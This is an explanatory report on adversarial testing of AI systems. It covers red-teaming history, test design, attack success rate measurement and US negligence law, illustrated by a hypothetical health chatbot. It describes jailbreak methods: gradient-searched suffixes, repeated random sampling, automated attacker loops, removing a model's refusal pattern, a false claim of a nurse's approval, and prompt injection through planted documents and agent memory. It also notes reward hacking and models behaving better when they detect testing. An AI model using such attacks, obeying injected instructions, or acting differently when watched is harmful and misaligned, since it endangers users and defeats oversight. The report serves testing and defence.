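# Standardising adversarial testing of AI systems, and what the lack of standards means for negligence

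## What adversarial testing, technical standards and negligence are

Adversarial testing of an AI system means deliberately trying to make it behave in ways its maker does not want, so that the maker can find and fix the weaknesses. A tester might try to get a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon or reveal another customer's data. Many methods exist, but there is no agreed standard for which to use, how hard to try, how to score the results or when to stop. This makes it difficult for engineers to compare two systems. People injured through a company's carelessness can usually sue for negligence, and testing too little can be careless, so judges and juries may also have to decide how much testing was enough without a standard to refer to.

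Suppose a company releases a chatbot that gives health advice. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learned to produce answers from huge amounts of text, which the company licenses from a larger developer. The company trains the model further to refuse requests for prescription doses, connects it to a library of medical leaflets and filters its output. Before release, the company runs 500 risky questions through the chatbot, and five employees spend a week trying to trick it. Some months later, a user asks how much of a heart medicine to take. The chatbot refuses. The user replies that a nurse has already approved a higher dose and that only the number is missing. The chatbot supplies a number, and the user takes that dose and ends up in hospital. Nobody at the company had tried that approach. This hypothetical case involves most of the difficulties in this subject.

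### The origin of red teaming

Militaries used adversarial testing long before programmers did. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. Military red teams have since also begun to attack their own side's plans to find unchecked assumptions. According to Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, the US Army began teaching this at Fort Leavenworth in 2004. One of the techniques comes from the Catholic Church, whose devil's advocate had to argue the other side.

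Computer security adopted red teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency used red teams to probe classified systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation, in order to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. Security professionals distinguish red teaming from penetration testing, which measures the weaknesses an attacker could exploit in a given target. A red team tests the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures, so it may gain access through a phone call to the front desk.

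Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recount in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and that several developers tried different forms of red teaming in 2022. Google DeepMind had one language model write test cases that exposed faults in a model. OpenAI brought in outside experts to examine its image generator DALL·E 2. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to attack its models and let them decide what counted as harmful. In October 2023 an executive order by President Biden defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, and directed NIST to write standards for it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

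A security red team plays an intruder, with the organisation as the potential victim. An AI red team also has to consider what the system itself produces and how it responds to users who mean no harm. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users". The patient with the heart medicine is close to being a normal user, since that person wanted a number and was not trying to break anything.

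This is partly why many authors loosely call every kind of adversarial testing "red teaming". The term is more useful when kept for open-ended testing, in which people or programs search for new failures, because other kinds of adversarial testing work differently.

### The parts of a test

Anyone who runs an adversarial test has to decide several things, knowingly or not. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives exact definitions of these things, and much of the later argument depends on them.

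The target system is the system under test, including its settings, tools and filters. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, a system $L$ that receives a prompt $P$ gives a response $R = L(P; \phi)$, where $\phi$ is the configuration, such as the hidden instructions, the amount of randomness in the answers and their maximum length. Changing $\phi$ changes the target, so the health-advice company cannot rely only on tests that the larger developer ran on the bare model. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) likewise consider the whole system, because an attacker goes for its weakest part, whether or not that part is the AI. A system can be unsafe even if each component is safe, and good controls can secure a system built from insecure components.

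A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. For the chatbot, the attacker could be an anxious patient with no technical skill and ten minutes to spare, a stranger with software that sends thousands of messages an hour, or someone who hides instructions in one of the leaflets the chatbot reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. These are different tests, and a system may do well on one and badly on another. A formal threat model has three components: the criteria for success, a distribution over the harmful requests that matter, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

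The attacker, a person or a program, then reworks a harmful request until the system complies. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The story about the nurse was a jailbreak, though the user had probably never heard the term.

The test also needs a judge, $J$, a person or program that decides whether the attack worked and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The judge stands in, often poorly, for the success rule, which describes what the testers care about. In the chatbot's case, the rule might be "a pharmacist would call this answer dangerous", while the judge is a simple program that looks for a number followed by "mg". That program would return 0 for an answer telling the patient to take two more tablets, even if a pharmacist would call it dangerous.

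From the judge's verdicts comes the figure that testers most often report, the attack success rate: the share of attack goals judged achieved. With $n$ goals and a single attempt at each, where $P_i'$ is the attacker's reworked version of request $P_i$, it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(P_i');\, P_i\big).$$

When testers make more than one attempt per goal, readers can't interpret the success rate unless they know how successes were counted. Suppose the company tries each of its 500 questions ten times, and 50 of the questions draw a dangerous answer exactly once while the rest never do. If one success in ten tries is enough, the rate is 50 out of 500, or 10%. If every try counts separately, the rate from the same transcripts is 50 out of 5,000, or 1%.

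### Fixed lists and open-ended search

The company in the example did two kinds of testing. Its list of 500 questions is a static test set, which is a fixed list of adversarial inputs that testers run unchanged on each system. A static set is easy to repeat, and two companies can run the same one, but it covers only the failures its writers thought of. The company's list may well have included a direct request for a dose of heart medicine, and the chatbot would have passed because it refused the first time.

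The week of attempted trickery was an example of red teaming. Singh and colleagues divide the usual exercise into four steps. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse the results to fix the problems and test later models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the advantage is that a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. A tester who sees the chatbot refuse can consider what might change its answer. An attack adjusted to a particular system and its defences is called an adaptive attack, and both people and programs can carry one out.

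A red team's result depends heavily on who is on the team. If five employees find nothing in a week, the chatbot may be robust, or the employees may not have thought of the right attacks, and the result alone is not enough to tell which. In practice the methods can be combined, since testers can add the failures a red team discovers to the fixed list.

### What a standard can fix

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing, describing or measuring something. A standard for adversarial testing could cover six things: vocabulary, process, measurement, reporting, the competence of testers, and the threshold for passing. Someone who says "there should be a standard" could mean any of these, so it is useful to separate them.

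Vocabulary is the easiest thing to standardise, and NIST's glossary entry is a small example from security. The next easiest is process, meaning the steps an organisation must take. Security teams already have rules of engagement, which specify in advance what the red team may attack and how. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI testers should adopt these rules, along with structured threat modelling. Under a process standard, however, the health-advice company could complete every required step and still release a dangerous chatbot.

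Measurement covers the items in the formula above: the settings of the target, the choice of judge, the number of attempts and the rule for counting them. Reporting covers what testers must disclose, and to whom. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice from computer security, whoever finds a flaw typically tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. This practice is harder to apply to AI models because many of their weaknesses have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues therefore expect disclosure to need longer timelines and involve more parties.

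The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts the composition of the testing team among the things that can significantly change the outcome. For example, a hospital pharmacist who has heard patients claim that somebody else already approved the dose might try that claim on an AI system, while a team of five software engineers might not think of it.

A pass or fail threshold is the hardest part of a standard to agree on. It might allow the chatbot to give a dangerous dose in no more than one in a thousand attempts by a patient of ordinary persistence. Such a rule has no definite meaning until the method of measurement is fixed, as the gap between 1% and 10% shows. Somebody must also decide how much danger is acceptable in return for the product's benefits.

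Singh and colleagues point out that military red teams deliberately work outside standard procedure, and that standardising them would threaten the independence that makes them useful. This is a serious objection to a checklist of attacks, which testers would complete and developers would learn to pass. It seems much weaker against common definitions or reporting rules, which leave testers free to try any attack.

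### Who writes standards, and when they bind

Recognised bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write many of the world's standards. Committees of experts draft a text and national members vote on it, which produces a consensus standard. In Europe, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI do similar work, partly at the request of the European Commission. NIST, by contrast, is a US government agency that publishes guidance and measurement methods but does not regulate private companies. Trade associations and developers also publish documents that they call standards or frameworks.

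A consensus standard is voluntary, but a contract or statute can make it binding. For instance, a hospital might make following a named standard a condition of buying the chatbot. A legislature may also give a regulator power to issue standards. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that US agencies can issue safety standards for consumer products and motor vehicles. A law can also offer a safe harbour, which protects a firm from liability, wholly or presumptively, if it meets stated conditions.

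Even a voluntary standard can matter in court. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that US courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence.

### Negligence

Negligence is a tort, a wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges rather than legislatures developed most of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements that the plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, the defendant breached it, the plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises, and the breach caused that injury.

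In negligence, whether the defendant owed a duty of care is a yes-or-no question. If it did, the standard of care is how much care the law required it to take. *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, from Lewis & Clark Law School, sets out the default standard as the care of a reasonable and prudent person in the same or similar circumstances. The Supreme Court of Canada's test, as reproduced on UBC Wiki, treats the two separately, requiring that the defendant owed a *duty* of care and that its behaviour breached the *standard* of care.

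The health-advice company's duty of care is probably easy to establish. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property, which a company owes to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. That clearly includes a patient asking about heart medicine. The duty is narrower for purely financial or emotional harm, but this patient was physically harmed and went to hospital.

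Testing bears on breach, the question of whether the company took reasonable care. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that answering it means weighing the foreseeable risk, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of adequate safeguards. This includes asking whether the company could have foreseen that a patient would claim to have a nurse's approval, and how much a second week of testing would have cost, against the chance of a poisoning. Ordinarily a jury decides what was reasonable. But violating a statute can itself prove unreasonableness if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Lawyers call this negligence per se, and an article in Lawfare gives traffic laws as an example. Custom, meaning what most firms in an industry actually do, can also serve as evidence, and for doctors the prevailing practice of the profession generally sets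 the standard itself.

Ramakrishnan explains that to prove causation, a plaintiff who complains of too little testing must show that the missing tests would have made a difference, for example because the company would then have delayed the release or added a safeguard. So the patient's lawyers have to argue not only that the chatbot caused the overdose, but also that a longer or better search would have turned up the story about the nurse and that the company would have acted on it. Courts often relax this burden when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Still, the argument depends on how reliably adversarial testing finds such failures, which is an empirical question.

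An injured person can also sue under product liability, which concerns the product more than the firm's conduct. The plaintiff generally has to show that a commercial seller sold something defective and that the defect caused the injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* separates manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its own specifications, from defects of design and of warning. The chatbot worked as the company built it, so the natural complaint is a design defect. Courts test for one by asking what safety consumers expect, or by weighing the design's risks against its benefits and the available alternatives. Product liability is often called "strict", meaning that careful conduct is no defence, but the label only partly fits design defects, since Ramakrishnan finds the risk-weighing test quite close to negligence in substance. Whether software counts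 as a product is also unsettled, whereas ordinary negligence clearly applies to AI developers.

If the chatbot harms the patient, the company's lawyers will say that 500 questions and a week of red teaming was a responsible effort for a firm of its size. The patient's expert will say that any competent tester would have tried a false claim of medical approval within the first hour. Each can cite some document or another company's practice in support, so the court must decide what it should judge the testing against.

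## How AI systems are tested adversarially

The failures a company can find in its AI system depend largely on how it tests the system. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) collects 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods. Programs carried out the attacks in 190 of them, and people did so in the other 38. The true share of testing by hand may be higher, because the researchers could only count what organisations had made public. Many of the methods need only the chat window that customers use, while a few need access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

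### Expert red teaming by hand

An expert exercise starts with a target system, a list of harms and a few people who know something about them. Each tester sends a request and reads the reply. If the system refuses, the tester guesses why and revises the request accordingly. The testers save their conversations, somebody grades them, and the team writes up which approaches worked. This produces a set of examples with explanations, but rarely a meaningful success rate, because the testers pursue whatever looks promising instead of sampling attacks at random.

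*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an unusually strict bounty programme for testing filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The organisers gave participants eight harmful questions and access to the filtered model through an API, which lets a person's own software send requests. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy for getting detailed answers to all eight questions. To set a standard for detail, the organisers first had a model without safeguards answer the questions. A language model then graded each jailbroken answer against a rubric, and an answer succeeded if it earned at least half of the unprotected model's score. Participants reported their own time spent on the task. When counting attempts, the organisers included only people who had more than 5% of their requests refused, because others might have been using the programme for something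 else.

Testers can do this work with a customer's access, so the main requirement is skilled people's time. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Majumdar and colleagues recommend technical staff for finding weaknesses in the model and subject specialists for judging real-world consequences. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* reports that some medical teams combine clinicians, computer scientists and bioethicists. Experts are good at finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to list, but they are much worse at finding rare failures, because one that occurs once in a thousand conversations will probably not occur in a week of manual testing.

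A second team following the same protocol will have different ideas and find different things. The wording of the instructions may also affect the results. Feffer and colleagues took five instruction sheets from real exercises, rewrote them into 45 versions and gave each version to the same attacking program. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the sheet included worked examples and 14.4% when it did not. This is only suggestive, because the sheets with examples also differed in other ways and no people took part.

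### Crowds and public exercises

Public exercises involve more testers but less expertise. Organisers write a short brief, set up a chat interface, recruit volunteers or paid crowdworkers and give each person a fixed amount of time. Participants submit conversations they think went wrong. The organisers then check the submissions, discard duplicates and sort the rest by type. Majumdar and colleagues recount that, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

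A crowd of testers has more varied language and experience than a small expert team can have, and it includes people who write like ordinary users. Each attempt costs little, but checking thousands of them is expensive. Crowds are also likely to miss attacks that need specialist knowledge or several days of work.

Some organisers recruit testers from among the people a failure would hurt. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports an exercise with people who are targets of stereotypes. These testers can recognise harmful remarks that others might overlook, but provoking a system into making such remarks can distress them. The researchers limited each session to 45 minutes, promised full pay to anyone who stopped early and had a counselling psychologist watch for signs of distress. They acknowledge that these measures were feasible mainly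 because the study was small.

Public exercises are hard to repeat, because the next crowd will be different and the developer may have changed the system in the meantime. But researchers can turn the findings of a one-off exercise into a static test set. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, started from more than 150 prompts in which an 80-member interdisciplinary team had found medical errors. A physician removed the ambiguous ones, which left 131 that the researchers could run on any model.

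### Static test sets

With a static test set, most of the work comes before testing. Its makers write or collect adversarial questions, group them by type of harm, check that each one makes sense and choose a scoring method. A program then sends every question to the target unchanged, passes the replies to a judge and calculates a rate.

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, describe several current test sets. HarmBench contains roughly 500 harmful behaviours and includes its own judge for scoring responses. JailBench starts from 540 harmful requests in Chinese, which a program rewrites into 10,800 jailbreaks. S-Eval has more than 220,000 questions, all written by a language model. The review is more useful as a catalogue than as an overview of the field, because it excludes preprints, where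 much of this research first appears. Its search terms were also so broad that collections of photographs and handwritten digits came up more often than jailbreak sets.

Adversarial questions are now easy to generate, but checking them can take a lot of work. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a medical language model, researchers built a set of about 10,000 adversarial questions in Chinese. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed tasks for the project. Questions that the model failed five times went to an expert panel, which removed or rewrote any it could not agree on.

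Once a set of test prompts exists, running it takes little more than a customer's access and some computing time, unless people judge the answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 ordinary questions, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever, to four public chatbots in late 2024. Physicians judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The researchers call this red teaming, although nobody tried to trick the chatbots. A company that tested only against hostile users could miss these failures. Each question went to just one physician, so the study can't show how often a second would have disagreed.

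Static sets are the easiest method for another team to repeat, but the results won't match exactly. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the success rate varies from session to session because language models choose their words partly at random. Averaging over several runs, which they recommend, deals with much of this problem, so their claim that repeatability runs contrary to how these models work seems too strong. Changes to the product are harder to handle. While Draelos and colleagues were collecting answers, Meta replaced the model behind its public chatbot, so 15 of the 222 answers came from one version and 207 from the next.

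*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on mental-health chatbots, explains that a fixed list of questions also loses value once developers train on it. A model can learn to handle the published questions without getting safer in general. Varying the questions in controlled ways is a partial remedy. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) does this with clinical scenarios by changing the wording or the patient's demographic details, leaving out context, or adding conflicting information. With most question sets, testers still send one message and judge one reply, so they don't learn how the model responds when a user argues.

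### Optimising an input against the model's internals

Programs can also search for an attack directly if they have the model's weights. The best-known example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, from 2023. It adds a string of text $s$ to a harmful request $x$ and looks for the string that makes a compliant opening $y$, such as an agreement to help, as likely as possible:

$$s^* = \arg\max_s \; p(y \mid x, s).$$

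The program starts with an arbitrary string. It uses the model's gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model would affect its output, to estimate which replacements in the string are promising. It tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats, often hundreds of times. The finished string usually looks like gibberish.

GCG mattered because it turned jailbreaking into an optimisation problem that needed no human ingenuity. Its inventors also found that some strings worked on models whose weights they had never seen. Chouldechova and colleagues call running a string on the model used to produce it a direct attack, and running it on a different model a transfer attack. The health-advice company licenses its model and probably can't inspect the weights, so it could only test transfer attacks, using strings built on an openly available model.

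The method looks weak now. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (*What Counts as Attack Success?*, 2026) tried it with 520 harmful requests on two older open models from Meta. By their human labels, it succeeded on 4.2% of requests for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. They also tested an attack that alters the models themselves by removing an internal pattern associated with refusal. Its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher, depending on the model and the judge. So people who hold a model's weights may have much easier ways to get harmful answers than searching for a string of text that makes the model comply.

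GCG mainly requires computing power. Another team with the same weights, settings and random starting point can repeat the search almost exactly, which is rare among these methods. But filters can be trained to detect the gibberish GCG produces, and patients don't type gibberish into a health chatbot, so testers learn little from GCG about ordinary conversations.

### Repeated sampling and random variation

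A model's answers vary, so an attacker who fails once can ask again. Best-of-N automates this by making small random changes to a request, for example to its capitalisation or spelling. It sends up to $N$ versions, has a judge check the replies, and stops at the first success. Testers can use it without knowing the model's internals, as long as they are allowed to send many requests.

Suppose each attempt has probability $p$ of succeeding and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is

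$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after a hundred attempts and over 99% after five hundred. A system that looks nearly safe in a single attempt can therefore be almost certain to fail against someone who spends an afternoon running automated attempts.

A chatbot's average failure rate on single attempts isn't enough to predict how often it will fail when attempts are repeated. Two chatbots might each give a dangerous answer to 1% of single attempts. If the first has a 1% chance of failing on every question, it will have failed on about 63% of the questions after a hundred attempts at each. If the second always fails on one question in a hundred and never on the others, it will still have failed on only 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied a model's temperature, the setting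 that controls randomness. The average attack success rate for single attempts stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures, but the chances of success for individual prompts spread out much more.

The right number of attempts depends on the threat model. A patient who asks once faces the 1% chance of a dangerous answer, but if 10,000 patients ask, the company should expect about a hundred such answers, even though none of those patients is attacking the system. Repeated sampling is good at finding these rare failures and requires little beyond the queries themselves, but it is bad at finding new strategies, because randomly misspelling a question won't produce a different approach, such as a story about a nurse. Other teams can approximately reproduce the rate if they know $N$, the kinds of variation, the temperature and the judge.

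### Loops of attacker, target and judge

According to Srivastava and colleagues, most current automated red teaming uses an attacking model, a target and a judge. The tester gives the attacker a goal. The attacker writes a message, the target replies, and the judge decides whether the reply meets the goal. If it doesn't, the attacker reads the reply and tries something else, until it succeeds or runs out of turns. Human red teamers do roughly the same thing, but no human team could work as fast or at the same scale.

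Safety training can make a model refuse to write attacks, so Srivastava and colleagues note that testers often prefer older models as attackers, while a judge needs to be as capable as possible. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) report in *Audit tools of the trade* that the provider of GPT-5.6 Sol refused some of their attacker's requests as a possible cybersecurity risk. Claude Sonnet 5 refused so often as a judge that they replaced it with a panel of three open models.

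Pan and colleagues built an adversarial test using medical questions. From MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, they took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly. An attacking model could alter a question in six permitted ways, for instance by adding an irrelevant story, inserting a physically impossible measurement or asking which treatment is *not* the best. The attacking model had up to five rounds per question and stopped at the first wrong answer. Under these attacks, 94% of the previously correct answers became wrong.

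That figure is partly due to the test's rules. A single error in five rounds counted as a failure, and some of the alterations make an exam question trickier without resembling anything a patient would write. Physicians also found that 86% to 97% of the altered questions they checked were valid, depending on the alteration, so a few of the failures may be due to faulty questions. A second test, which is more relevant to chatbots, used 192 open-ended health conversations. The attacker rewrote the prompt only once, trying to make the model break a rule it had just followed, and the six strongest models still failed more than 70% of the time. All the models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

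Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, runs looser and usually longer conversations. The tester writes a short description of a situation to explore, called a seed instruction, and an "auditor" model invents the rest. According to Anthropic, the auditor can send messages, create imaginary tools and their results, and roll the conversation back to try another route. A judge then scores the whole transcript. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) limited the auditor to 30 turns, while Slater and colleagues allowed 60. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

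Automated loops save human time and can try many attacks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an automated search found failures at 3.9 times the rate of human experts who had the same number of queries. The comparison covers only one open model, and it probably favours the program, because people can think for an hour between queries and a limit on queries does not account for this.

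The main weakness is that results depend on details of the set-up. Slater and colleagues tested for reward hacking, in which a coding agent uses an illegitimate workaround to complete an impossible task. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered one target's average score from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale. Giving it records of the target's past behaviour raised another target's average from 1.7 to 6.1, and much of that kind of increase appeared even when the auditor was given only a summary of the benchmark behind the records. Some models also detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used more realistic scenarios to try to reduce this problem.

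Another team running the same code is likely to get different conversations. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that scores on one of Petri's measures stabilised after about ten reruns. AI judges add their own errors, which testers can estimate by having people grade a sample. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 13 used human graders.

### Agents and prompt injection

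An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by sending email, running code or changing a database. The tester builds an environment with the relevant tools and accounts, gives the agent a task and records what it does. In a prompt-injection test, the tester also plants an instruction in a web page or document that the agent will read. The result can be easier to judge here, since the tester checks whether the agent carried out the instruction.

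*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct injection, where the user's prompt overrides the developer's instructions, from indirect injection, where the overriding instruction comes from outside material and the user may be innocent. To test for indirect injection, testers need control over that material and access to the whole system, including its tools.

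Building a safe copy of a working environment takes effort, and testing an agent in a real one could cause damage, so some testers have a model make up the tool results. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares Petri, which simulates every tool this way, with an attacker that works on agents carrying out real commands in a live environment. Target models refused between 20% and 79% of the time with Petri and never with ANCHOR. The researchers credited the ANCHOR attacker's special training and the software around it, after giving Petri the same tasks and a stronger attacker did not close the gap. The comparison therefore doesn't by itself show that simulated tools make agents more cautious.

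Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested chatbots that had no access to tools. They wrote 12 clinical scenarios, each a six-turn conversation, and ran every scenario three times on each of three small commercial models. Halfway through, a program inserted hidden text into the patient's message, in some cases fake evidence that a dangerous drug was safe. The models then gave an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without the hidden text. In a smaller test with one scenario, three of the leading models of October 2025 recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 conversations.

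These results assume an attacker who can already alter messages on their way to the model, for example through malicious code in the patient's browser. They do not show how likely an attacker is to gain that access. Lee and colleagues published only a redacted example of the hidden text and offer the rest to journal editors and qualified reviewers on request. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes the experiment harder to repeat.

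Agents that remember earlier sessions need tests that span several sessions. Srivastava and colleagues describe attacks in which an instruction is stored in an agent's memory and takes effect in a later conversation. A tester who resets the system after every task will miss these attacks.

### Four tests of the health-advice chatbot

Suppose the health-advice company tries four of these methods on the same version of its chatbot. The results below are invented.

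The chatbot first answers the static set of 500 questions, and 496 of its answers are acceptable. The other four questions are about children, and the chatbot wrongly quotes a leaflet about adult doses. A developer fixes the problem in an afternoon. The chatbot correctly refuses the direct request for a dose of heart medicine.

Then two hospital pharmacists spend three days testing the chatbot. On the first morning, one of them tells it that a nurse has already approved the dose, a claim she often hears from patients, and the chatbot gives her a dose. They find five more versions that work, with a doctor, a relative or an old prescription in place of the nurse. They can explain what the failures have in common, but they don't know how often real patients would trigger them.

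Next, an attacking model gets 100 goals and up to twenty turns for each. It succeeds on 38, mostly after the tenth message, when the imaginary patient has become more and more distressed. Neither pharmacist had kept a single conversation going that long. An employee reads the transcripts and finds that the judge counted six harmless answers as dangerous, so the true number is 32.

Finally, a tester hides an instruction in one of the medical leaflets. The chatbot follows it in 12 of 20 conversations, even though the patients ask ordinary questions. Training the model to refuse more requests would do little to prevent this. The company needs to control who can edit the library and stop the chatbot from following instructions in leaflets.

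The company could now truthfully report a failure rate of 0.8%, 32% or 60%. The pharmacists could not give it a rate, but they were the ones who found the route that put the patient in hospital. The attacking model might have found it too, but only if someone had included that kind of request among its goals.

### The choices a tester must make

Testers make most of the choices behind such differences before the first attack, and they don't always write them down.

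| Choice | Options in recent practice | Effect on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An ordinary patient, as in Draelos and colleagues; someone who can alter messages, as in Lee and colleagues | Decides which failures count. |
| Access | Chat window; API; control over documents or tools; model weights | More access allows stronger attacks, which may be unrealistic for the product. |
| Attempts | One answer per question in Draelos and colleagues; three runs per scenario in Lee and colleagues; many random variations in Best-of-N | More attempts reveal rarer failures and raise any rate that counts a single success. |
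| Turns | One message; up to five rounds in Pan and colleagues; up to 60 auditor turns in Slater and colleagues | Short tests miss refusals that give way under pressure. |
| Judge | A search for refusal phrases; a safety classifier; a language model with a rubric; physicians | Each makes different mistakes. Experts cost most and can still disagree. |
| Success rule | Any answer that is not a refusal; half the unprotected model's score in *Constitutional Classifiers++*; an unsafe recommendation at a set turn in Lee and colleagues | A loose rule counts harmless answers, and a strict one can leave out partial but useful help. |
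| Stopping rule | The first wrong answer or five rounds in Pan and colleagues; a fixed time or number of queries; the point where new attempts stop revealing new failures | Stopping early leaves failures undiscovered. A result of "nothing found" means little without this rule. |

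## When two test results can be compared

The health-advice company could report a failure rate of 0.8%, 32% or 60% for the same version of its chatbot. Suppose a competitor announces that attacks on its chatbot succeed 12% of the time. A hospital choosing between the two can't tell from these numbers which is safer, because it doesn't know what each number estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues set out conditions under which two attack success rates can support a conclusion about safety, and argue that many published comparisons don't meet them.

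### What a success rate estimates

Suppose that in a medical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the usual one. These figures describe the people in the trial, but doctors use them to estimate how well each treatment would work for patients in general. Comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on the other would be a mistake, and a larger trial would not correct it.

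An attack success rate likewise describes one particular set of attacks, and testers use it to estimate the chance of success across a wider range of goals. With one attempt per goal, that chance is

$$a = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(P');\, P) = 1\,\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of harmful requests that matter, $s$ is the success rule, and $L$, $P$ and $P'$ are the system, the request and its reworked version, as before. An actual test uses a finite list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and the judge $J$ in place of $s$. The measured rate can therefore be wrong because the list is unrepresentative, because the judge makes mistakes, or by chance.

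Two rates can be compared fairly only if the quantities they are meant to measure are comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity. A tester comparing two chatbots should hold the success rule, the goals and the attack conditions constant, so that only the chatbot differs. A tester comparing two attacks should hold everything else constant, including the number of attempts.

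Running the same procedure twice does not guarantee comparable results. If a developer trains the new version of a model on the test questions, its results can't be fairly compared with the old version's, even though both versions took the same test. Results from different procedures can sometimes be compared. A company that sells its chatbot in Canada needs different questions in English and French, but it can still compare the results if one definition of failure covers both. That definition must be relevant to safety as well as precise. A tester could count every answer containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure, and measure that perfectly, without learning anything about safety.

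### One answer against the best of 392

A clear example of a bad comparison involves two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023. Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. They reported a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for GCG, which searches for a string of text to add to the request. They concluded that their method was more effective.

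Chouldechova and colleagues examined how each figure was counted. For GCG, the program spent 500 steps improving the string for each request, then generated one response for the judge to assess. For Generation Exploitation, the program tried 49 settings and drew eight responses from each, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. Letting the judge pick would have raised the success rate only modestly, so the procedure comes close to measuring whether *any* of the 392 responses succeeded.

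Extra attempts can greatly increase the measured success rate. A request with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$ of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but its score of 0.89 against GCG's 0.31 is no evidence of that. A fairer test would take 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced along the way, generate a response to each, and count a success if any of them worked. This would equalise the number of responses but not the computing power, because GCG needs much more of it to produce each string. The tester would therefore have to decide whether an attacker is more likely to run short of queries or of computing power.

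Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment to find out what the settings contributed, using the same 100 requests and drawing 49 responses under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. Most of the settings therefore made the answers more varied but hardly made a typical answer more dangerous. More variety raises the measured success rate when only the best of many attempts counts.

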